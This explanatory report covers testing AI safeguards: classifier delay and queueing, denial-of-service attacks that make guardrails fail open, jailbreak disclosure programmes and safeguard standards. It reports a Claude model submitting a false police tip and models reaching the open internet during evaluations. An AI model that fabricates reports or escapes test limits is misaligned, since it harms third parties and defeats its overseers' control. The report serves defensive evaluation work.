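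Delay matters more when text is checked while the model writes it. If the model produces 80 words a second and the verdict comes half a second late, the reader has already seen 40 words. Checking in batches of 20 words can add another quarter of a second while the first harmful word waits for its batch to fill, which raises the total to 60 words. The software then has to act on the verdict, which took up to 128 more tokens in Anthropic's first bounty programme.

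A leak of forty words is enough to reveal a password but usually too short for a long set of instructions. The software can prevent the leak by showing only text that the classifier has already approved, which delays every word by half a second. If the classifier is slow, the answer then pauses instead of appearing unchecked.

Review afterwards can undo slow or reversible harms and stop a mistake from recurring, but it can't prevent a harm that is quick and permanent. If the assistant wrongly pays $30 every day, a nightly review stops the error after one payment, while a review that comes 72 days later stops it after 72 payments, or $2,160.

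### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Anthropic took that long to discover that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. As part of an automated test, the model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

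The dates come from a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | July 18 | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it and ends the test process | September 28 | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 81 |

The police called the delay unacceptable. The harm was small because the website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never went to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but Anthropic's review did not contribute to that outcome. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 81 days on a false lead before anyone warned them.

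Ending the test process prevented further tips but couldn't withdraw the one already sent, so the nine days between discovery and notification are also part of the delay. US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip on unsolved homicide*. This may shorten that gap in future incidents, but only after the company has discovered them.

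Detection also took longer than stopping the evaluations in an earlier case. Anthropic dates the first of several incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations to April 2026. It began reviewing the transcripts on July 23, 12 to 16 weeks later, found evidence that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

Reviewing everything also takes a lot of computing. The company later searched 481 million transcripts, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. At one second per transcript, a single copy of a program would take about 15 years, and a thousand copies running at once would take five or six days.

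Anthropic has instead put some checks before the action. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Even a fast check could have approved the police tip if it applied the same rules as the model's instructions, which ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't forbid submitting forms.

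After the October report, Anthropic kept its internal evaluations off the live internet until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also tested new blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is a useful regression test, but it doesn't show how the tools handle unfamiliar actions or how quickly they respond when many agents run at once.

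### Why average delay misleads

Suppose the office gate is nearly idle. It finishes 98 of every 100 checks in 50 milliseconds, and the other two take five seconds each. The average is 149 milliseconds, well within a 200-millisecond deadline, but one check in 50 finishes almost five seconds late.

The problem shows up in the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of verdicts arrive, which is five seconds here. The 95th percentile is still 50 milliseconds, so a supplier who reports only that figure hides the problem, as reporting only the average would. The deadline-miss rate, the share of verdicts that arrive late or not at all, is 2%, but the firm's claim allows only 0.1%.

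In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues propose a measure called Extra Delay, the average response time of the model with its guardrail minus the average without it. Like any average, it can hide differences between requests, and it can even be negative. Suppose a model takes 4 seconds to answer, and a guardrail takes 0.2 seconds to check each prompt. If half the test requests are attacks and the guardrail blocks them all, the average response time falls from 4 seconds to 2.2, even though every honest user waits 0.2 seconds longer.

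If a test program waits for each verdict before sending the next request, no queue can form, however slow the gate is. The program should instead send ten requests a second, as the office would, whether or not the gate keeps up. Testers should also count every check that never finished as a missed deadline, since the slowest checks are the most likely to be missing from the log.

### The queue at the office gate

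At its peak, the gate runs ten 50-millisecond checks a second, so it is busy only half the time, but a check that arrives while another is running has to wait.

The simplest queueing model assumes that checks arrive at random moments and that their lengths vary randomly around the average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If *a* checks arrive per second and the gate can complete *m* per second, the average time from request to verdict is

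1 / (*m* − *a*) = 1 / (20 − 10) = 0.1 seconds

Half of the 100-millisecond delay is spent waiting. The delay rises steeply as the load approaches the gate's capacity of 20 checks a second. At 19 checks a second, the average delay would be one second.

In this model, the share of verdicts that take longer than *t* seconds is e^(−(*m* − *a*)*t*). For the office deadline of 0.2 seconds, that is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. The 99th percentile delay is about 460 milliseconds. The gate is idle half the time and its average delay is well inside the deadline, but it misses the deadline 135 times as often as the firm's claim allows. To meet the claim, the supplier would have to cut the average check time from 50 milliseconds to about 22.

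The model overestimates delay if the checks all take about the same time. If each check takes exactly 50 milliseconds, the average time to a verdict falls to 75 milliseconds and about 1.5% of verdicts are late, which still breaks the limit. Delays may be worse in real traffic, because one batch of mail can trigger many actions at once.

#### When a few checks take much longer

Now suppose that 2% of checks take 100 times longer, or five seconds each. The work that arrives every second is

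10 × (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 5) = 1.49 seconds

Demand is about 1.5 times capacity, so the queue grows without limit. After ten minutes, a new check would wait about five minutes. Slow checks overload the gate once they make up about 1% of the total, or one every ten seconds.

Even a smaller share does damage. If arrivals are random, the average wait before a check begins is

*a* × (average of the squared check times) / (2 × (1 − *u*))

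where *u* is the share of time the gate is busy. Because the times are squared, one check of five seconds counts as much as 10,000 checks of 50 milliseconds. If one check in 200 takes five seconds, the gate is busy about 75% of the time and still keeps up, but the average wait rises from 25 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds.

Long checks are also easy to miss in a test. While the gate spends five seconds on one of them, 50 others arrive, and clearing the backlog takes another five seconds, so about 100 verdicts miss the deadline. If this happens once in 20,000 checks, it alone makes about 0.5% of verdicts late, five times the firm's limit. Yet a five-minute test at ten checks a second has an 86% chance of containing no such check. The rule of three doesn't help here, because late verdicts come in clusters and the 3,000 results are not independent. Several long runs at different times would be better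 evidence.

### How a time limit turns slowness into a bypass or an outage

An attacker can cause such delays on purpose. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that denial-of-service attacks could make guardrails for agents up to 148 times slower, hold up other agents sharing the same checker, and remove protection altogether where systems fail open.

The office can't wait forever for a verdict, so its software needs a time limit, say one second. If the software stops waiting but the classifier goes on working through the abandoned checks, the queue keeps growing. Within a few minutes, almost every check exceeds the limit, including those on honest payments. At ten actions a second, almost all of the 36,000 actions an hour then have no verdict in time. A gate that fails open executes these actions unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks them, which brings the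 office to a standstill.

If reaching the limit also cancels the check, the gate is free to run other checks. Only the 2% of checks that are slow end without a verdict, which is 720 actions an hour. But a fraudster may be able to influence which checks are slow, so the office's usual rate of harm is a poor guide to how many of the 720 are harmful. Sending them all to a person isn't realistic, because at two minutes each, an hour's worth would take 24 hours of work.

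The software can offer reduced service as an option between normal service and none. For cars, Yang and Wang suggest a degraded mode in which the vehicle slows down, keeps a greater distance and alerts the driver. They also suggest switching to a simpler backup controller that doesn't use AI. When the office gate falls behind, the software could stop payments to new accounts, allow small payments to established suppliers and keep filing documents. An outsider could still trigger the degraded mode, but would gain less from it.

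### What a delay test should report

Testers should try to slow the gate using only the access and budget that the threat model gives the attacker. In the office, that means sending mail. They should use a separate copy of any shared service, because a successful test on the live one would delay other customers. The firm needs four results.

1. Delay by percentile under hostile input. The report should give the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and the deadline-miss rate, both for ordinary traffic and while testers are trying to slow the gate. For a harmful payment, the clock should stop when the bank's records show that the payment is dead.

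2. Effects on other users. If several firms share the checker, testers attack through one firm's account and measure how long the others wait. The same applies to several assistants in one office.

3. Behaviour at the time limit. The testers count how many actions the software executed, blocked or left pending without a verdict. They also check whether a timeout cancels the work or only abandons it.

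4. Recovery. A ten-minute overload of the kind described above leaves about 294 seconds of unfinished work. Ordinary peak traffic takes up half of the gate's time, so clearing the backlog takes almost another ten minutes. If the software sends each timed-out check a second time, arrivals can double to 20 a second, which is the gate's full capacity. The backlog may then remain after the attack has stopped.

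### Time caps, separate capacity and staged checks

Limiting how long each check can run is the simplest protection. The table is based on the assumptions that 2% of checks would take five seconds without a cap and that the gate actually cancels a check when it reaches the cap.

| Cap on one check | Work arriving per second | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 seconds | Grows without limit |
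| 1 second | 0.69 seconds | About 360 milliseconds |
| 200 milliseconds | 0.53 seconds | About 35 milliseconds |

The one-second cap keeps the gate running but doesn't meet the firm's deadline. The shorter cap almost removes the queue but cuts off legitimate checks that need more time, such as a check on a long contract. With either cap, the firm has to decide what to do with actions that get no verdict.

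Separate capacity keeps one user's overload from affecting the others. Suppose ten firms like this one could either have their own gates or share a gate ten times as fast. In the simplest model, the shared gate returns a verdict in 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 100 for the separate ones. It is also harder to overload, because filling it takes about one slow check a second, compared with one every ten seconds for a separate gate. But when the shared gate fills up, all ten firms lose their protection or their service. Limiting how much of the shared gate's time each firm can use keeps most of the speed and contains the damage, although a firm under attack will then reach its limit sooner.

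Inside the office, the order to stop payments needs its own route. If it joins the same queue as everything else, a five-minute backlog delays it by five minutes instead of the claimed two seconds, when the firm most needs payments to stop quickly.

Staged checking runs a quick test on every case and sends only the suspicious ones to the full classifier. In Anthropic's newest classifier system, these make up about 5.5% of traffic. If the quick test took 5 milliseconds and the full one 50, a single gate could serve all ten firms, at 100 checks a second in total, and be busy 78% of the time. But that figure depends on how many cases look suspicious. If an attacker raised the share from 5.5% to 10%, the gate would have no spare capacity. Testers should therefore measure delay with far more suspicious traffic than usual. The second stage also can't catch a harmful action that the first has cleared.

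The first stage is hardest to slow down if the amount of work it does doesn't depend on what an attacker writes. Yang and Wang's monitors do a fixed amount of work on each rule for every new reading from the car. The one they measured used less than 0.1% of the processor time the pedestrian detector needed. An attacker could still overload such a check by sending more cases, but not by making one case harder. The work of checking the office's $500 daily cap doesn't depend on what an attacker writes either, so if the cap runs separately from the classifier, it still limits the loss while the classifier is stuck.

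## Who does the testing and what current standards ask for

The supplier of the office gate could run every bypass, failure and delay test described so far, then show the firm only the ones the gate passed. An outside tester has less reason to hide a bad result but usually has less access to the gate. The firm should ask who did the testing, what access they had, who paid them and whether they were free to publish.

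### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Usual access | Skill | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything, including code and logs | Knows the design best | Wants the product released | The company decides |
| Paid outside experts | Whatever the contract allows | Specialists, often few | Want to be hired again | The contract decides |
| Public bounty programme | The public interface | Very mixed | Paid only for a qualifying find | Often none without consent |
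| Government institute | Often more than the public gets | Specialists in the main dangers | Public safety, but may need the developer's cooperation | Partial, sometimes without naming the product |
| Independent laboratory | The public interface | Varies | Gains attention from striking results | The greatest, within the law |

A developer's own team can crash the classifier on purpose, withhold its outputs and flood a private copy with traffic. An outsider can't safely do any of this to a live service. But the team shares the designers' assumptions, and outsiders such as Tramèr and colleagues have broken defences that survived their designers' own adaptive tests.

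Paid outside experts bring fresh ideas and often knowledge that the developer lacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, recommended that testers include experts on the harm in question and work in realistic deployment environments (CDT, 2024). Microsoft now works with universities, researchers and regional experts through its External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The contract largely determines what such testers miss. For example, testers hired to examine only the office assistant's mailbox will not look for a second login to the bank.

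A bounty programme reaches people no company would think to hire, but it pays only for reports that meet its rules. Someone who gets partway to a bypass has no reason to report it, so the developer never learns of it. Sorting the reports also takes work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support such programmes but warn of significant overheads and advise developers to get their basic security practices in order first.

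Government institutes can often see more than the public does, but many depend on developers to invite them. The UK AI Security Institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI a voluntary collaboration. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot. If the developer changes the classifier a week later, the institute's result may no longer hold.

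An independent laboratory can publish without anyone's permission, but it usually can't tell whether the model's training, a filter on the prompt or a filter on the answer stopped an attack. It also takes a legal risk. Developers' usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers, and the usual protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

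Test reports are often vague about how much access the testers had to the system. Smart Thinking, a website that presents think-tank research, lists a recommendation that everyone use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. In ordinary usage, black-box testers see only the system's inputs and outputs, white-box testers also see its internals, and grey-box testers have access somewhere in between. A firm that reads "independently tested" should ask which kind of access the testers had.

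### Publishing a result without publishing the attack

Readers can't check a reported bypass without seeing it, but anyone who sees it may be able to use it. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI therefore removed operational details from the public report and gave the companies a full version in advance. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can also request the full version. Other readers have to trust that the 67 building blocks are as ordinary as FAR.AI says.

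A tester can publish much of what a reader needs without helping an attacker, including the number of attempts, the tester's level of access, the model version, the date, the success rate and the grader's error rates. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, also recommend keeping a log of prompts and answers with a hash registry. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the tester publishes it on the day of the test, an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has altered it.

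Secrecy does more damage when it hides whole tests. Suppose ten teams attack the office gate under contracts that let the supplier veto publication, and three obtain a payment. If the supplier blocks those three reports, the firm reads seven accurate ones and concludes that nobody can beat the gate. A public list of every test the supplier commissioned would show that three reports were missing, without revealing anything about the attacks.

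### The August 2026 proposal for reporting jailbreaks

Someone without a contract who finds a dangerous jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons. Participants had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they couldn't see the rubric used to grade their reports. Anthropic's terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement,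 publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

The proposal asks developers to make four changes now:

1. Narrow the non-disclosure agreements. They would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers.
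2. Publish the rubric for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
3. Accept reports all year, for both weapons and cyberattacks.
4. Regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with other developers.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports and grade them all against one rubric. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem. Then it would pay the finder, help them publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process.

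Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, so both might benefit from a system that pays and credits people who find them. Their account of the current gaps is still specific enough for others to check.

The hardest question is whether a jailbreak can be fixed the way a software flaw can. Delaying publication works if the flaw is fixed before the delay ends. A classifier trained on a reported jailbreak may block that one but miss a variant, and even a general description of the jailbreak could then help someone find the variant. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers to rely on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The clearinghouse could settle the question case by case by testing variants before allowing publication.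 It would also hold a large collection of working attacks, which would make it a target for theft.

### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute has published a procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Here it is with the office gate as the example.

1. State the requirement. The firm's limit of 1 in 100 outsiders is one, with its attacker and its budget of 1,000 messages written down.
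2. List the safeguards. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who have access from causing harm, from access safeguards, which keep people out altogether. The gate is a system safeguard, and a block on mail from known fraudsters is an access safeguard. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective, for example by updating the classifier when new attacks appear.
3. Document the evidence. It can come from attacks on the whole system or on single parts, from fixed data sets, and from automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to gather this evidence or to assess what the developer gathered.
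4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can make an old result worthless.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute suggests showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without sensitive details.

A template turns the procedure into questions for the developer to answer. The institute later gave an example of the final justification, written as a safety case, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

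The procedure has no pass mark, so a supplier could state a requirement to stop half of all frauds and complete all five steps with a poor gate. But the firm could read that requirement and reject it.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI took the opposite approach and set a minimal requirement that a model can visibly fail. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, covers the same five areas as FAR.AI's tests of leading models, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get usable help from the model in these areas.

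The list has 67 techniques. According to Timm and colleagues, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to make the model more compliant, 17 transform the content and 6 are prepared follow-up messages. FAR.AI mostly adapted public ideas instead of copying public prompts, because developers tend to block exact prompts that circulate widely.

All 67 attacks are static, meaning they don't adapt to the target's responses. An attack may use a language model to rewrite a request, as long as that model never sees those responses. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of Version 1.0 because each needs its own costly search, but it plans to add them later.

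This makes a failure much more informative than a pass. If 80% of weak safeguards fail the standard but only 1% of strong ones do, a failure multiplies the odds that the safeguards are weak by 80. A pass multiplies the odds that they are strong by only about 5, since 99% of strong safeguards and 20% of weak ones would pass. These percentages are invented, but a failure is still much more informative because the attacks require few resources and several developers already stop them. Timm and colleagues accept that a pass doesn't guarantee security.

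The standard has two other weaknesses. FAR.AI's tests use only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would score perfectly on that part. Because the threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75%, an attack that works on 70% of the requests doesn't count as universal, even though it would still be useful to a criminal.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its resilience gap

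MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025, first gives the model hazardous requests in plain form. It then applies publicly known jailbreaks to such requests and has the same automated grader judge both sets of answers. Goel and colleagues define the result as

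resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. The tests covered only models that anyone can download, and MLCommons didn't name them, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a product.

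The gap is useful only alongside the two rates it is calculated from, because a bad model can also have a small gap. If one model's rate of safe answers falls from 99% to 89% under attack, its gap is 10 points. If another's falls from 60% to 55%, its gap is only 5 points, but it gives unsafe answers about four times as often under attack.

The grader can also distort the gap. Suppose the true share of a model's answers that are safe falls from 95% on plain requests to 75% under attack, a gap of 20 points. The grader flags 95% of unsafe answers to plain requests but only 60% of those given under attack, perhaps because some are in code, and it never flags a safe answer. The measured share of safe answers will then be about 95% on plain requests and 85% under attack, a gap of only about 10 points.

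This problem delayed the next version. MLCommons had planned to release Version 1.0 in early 2026, but in February it instead released Version 0.7, which contains a method and no scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had measured the grader's reliability separately for each kind of attack, so comparative results could have misled people. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed Version 0.5, marked as a draft, as its jailbreak benchmark.

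Version 0.7 assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model. Testers can then report results by category and see whether a better score reflects a better model or an easier mix of attacks. The attacker is an outside user who sends a single prompt and sees only the model's replies. Maple and colleagues exclude longer conversations, languages other than English, and instructions planted in documents or tool results. A fraudster's invoice to the office assistant is an attack of that last kind, so the score does not measure how well a model resists it.

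### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

The UK procedure, the Minimal Standard and the MLCommons benchmark are all voluntary. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose harms could spread widely. These companies must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks.

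The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

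But the Act doesn't specify which tests count as good evidence, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their results show how much the choice matters. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, with each item reworded in several ways and placed in a simulated work setting. When they scored each item by its worst response instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

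A voluntary Code of Practice supplies more detail. Companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Those that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused in July 2025, complaining that the Code goes far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

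The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signatories must test these safeguards with at least state-of-the-art techniques, and consider whether they work as planned and whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or a search finds nobody qualified.

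The chapter also protects outside evaluators. A signatory may not retaliate against those who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publication would materially increase the risk. These terms are much more generous than the bounty agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise, although they may not help people who have already signed one.

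All these commitments apply to providers of the most advanced models, not to makers of AI systems built on them. If the office supplier only builds its gate around someone else's model, the chapter doesn't apply to it.

California's SB 53, a binding state law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches national and international standards and the use of third parties to assess safeguards, but the law does not prescribe a test. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how one document might try to meet both SB 53 and the European Code.

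NIST AI 800-1, a federal draft guideline on misuse, recommends practices but is not binding. In comments on the 2024 version, CDT asked that it advise developers to tell their customers how uncertain it is that tests of a model's guardrails still apply to products built on it. The office faces the same problem. Federal testing can still have serious consequences. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards while an export-control order kept the model off the market, and no public standard defined what the safeguards had to achieve.

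### Six questions for each standard

The table shows what each text requires or recommends. "Partly" means the text addresses the matter but leaves out something important, and "no" means it contains no such requirement. The entries for the UK steps follow the institute's published summary.

| Standard | Stated threat model? | Adaptive attack? | Independent tester? | False alarm rate? | Failure test? | Delay test? |
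|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK five steps (voluntary) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minimal Standard 1.0 (voluntary) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| MLCommons 0.7 (voluntary) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| California SB 53 (binding) | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

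FAR.AI is independent of the companies it ranks, but its standard doesn't forbid a developer from doing its own testing. The UK steps, Article 55 and the Code all call for some kind of attack, but none of them clearly requires attackers to revise their methods after each failure, so a company could run a fixed list of old jailbreaks and call it adversarial testing. The Code's entry for failure is "partly" because it covers safeguards that someone has deactivated but doesn't require a developer to crash a classifier and check whether the model carries on without it.

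None of the six requires a false alarm rate. This is a serious omission because a developer can improve the miss rate by blocking more. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends publishing false alarm rates on harmless prompts together with how easily people can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends reporting results separately for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may come with different safeguards, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

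The last two columns are almost empty, probably because most of these texts were written to address dangerous answers. A chat model that gives away part of a recipe for a weapon does harm through its text, which testers can judge without time pressure. For an agent that makes payments, timing and the surrounding software also matter. A supplier could meet the requirements in every row of the table with a gate that approves all payments after a one-second timeout.

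Outsiders can't easily fill this gap alone, because failure and delay tests need access that usually only the developer has. The firm could divide the work in its contract. The supplier would provide a test copy and cause the faults, while an independent tester chose which faults to cause and when, without telling the supplier in advance. The tester would read the results from the test bank's records instead of the supplier's log.

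## Turning test results into a decision to rely on a mechanism

Suppose the independent tester reports that 1 in 100 outsiders who send the office assistant 1,000 messages obtains a payment. To decide whether to use the gate, the firm also needs to know how many people will try that hard and how much it would lose each time one succeeds. If five fraudsters a month try, and each success costs $1,000 before anyone notices, the expected loss is $50 a month. If the bank's own fraud checks stop half of those payments, the loss is $25. If the same gate guarded transfers of $1 million and the bank checked nothing, the expected loss would be $50,000 a month. An assistant that saves $3,000 of staff time a month is worth the risk in the office but not in the business that makes million-dollar transfers.

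The number of attackers can matter as much as their success rate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year.

Risk management standards separate measuring a risk from judging whether it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual order, in which an organisation sets its criteria, analyses the risk, and then compares the results with the criteria. If it set the criteria after seeing the results, it could choose ones that the results already meet.

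### From red-team hours to added risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that the argument must be about an outcome, so a developer that shows only that it used the best available tests has not made a safety case.

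*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here is someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause harm counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on prompts and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for known jailbreaks.

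Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask, and keep it hidden from the team that builds the safeguards. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer them. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests answered.

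The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would find few jailbreaks and give erratic results. In the main test, the software only notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A second group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the testers can't try.

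Leaving the safeguards unrepaired during testing would also distort the results, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in an afternoon. A real novice can use only a few answers a day and may find the jailbreak blocked the next day. The developer therefore repairs the safeguards every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. It then combines the testers' curves, including the time for bans, into one estimate of the effort needed to get a given number of answers.

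#### The calculation with numbers

Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this with the success curve *p*₀ for a world without the assistant and again with the curve *p*₂ for the guarded assistant. The added risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is *R*₂ − *R*₀. (Their printed formula for *R*₀ contains the curve for the unguarded assistant, evidently a misprint.)

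The red-team result enters through *p*₂. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. The guarded novice gets equally far, only later:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*₁ is the success curve with the unguarded assistant.

Clymer and colleagues give no values for these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. A novice makes two requests a day, and testers need an extra day per answer to evade the safeguards. Sixty answers then take 30 days without safeguards and 90 days with them. Any number of answers takes three times as long with safeguards, so a novice who gives up after 90 days with them has the same chance of success as one who gives up after 30 days without them.

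| Attempt ends after | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 days | 10% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Weighted average | | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.9% |

With 20 attempts a year and $50 million of damage per success, *aD* is $1 billion a year. The expected damage is $8 million a year without the assistant, $41 million with the assistant but without safeguards, and $9 million with both. The safeguards reduce the added risk from $33 million to $1 million a year.

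When safeguards are very strong, the developer should use the larger of *p*₂ and *p*₀ in the formula, because a frustrated novice can ignore the assistant and work without it. If each answer took ten extra days, for example, even the most patient novice would make almost no progress with the assistant, and the uncorrected formula would wrongly imply that releasing it prevents nearly $8 million of damage a year.

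#### Measured and judged inputs

Only the evasion time *E*(*r*) comes from attacks on the safeguards, and experts adjust even that. Experts also judge the number of attempts, the damage, how long novices persist and how often they would succeed without the assistant. For *p*₁ and *Q*, they can use tests of what the unguarded model can do, but they must still judge how well those results apply to real attempts.

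The inputs set by judgment can easily have the largest effect on the answer. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage, than about other inputs. In the example, 200 attempts a year instead of 20 would raise the added risk to $10 million, even with the same red-team result.

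### The threshold and the months after release

The developer also has to turn a phrase like "high risk" into a number. Suppose it sets the limit for added risk at $5 million a year. Under that limit, it could sell the guarded assistant, which adds $1 million a year in risk, but not the unguarded one.

Feakins and colleagues would require the developer to keep reducing risk after meeting the limit. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If a $10,000 change to the classifier would halve the remaining $1 million of risk, the developer should make it. A named risk owner must then accept whatever risk remains.

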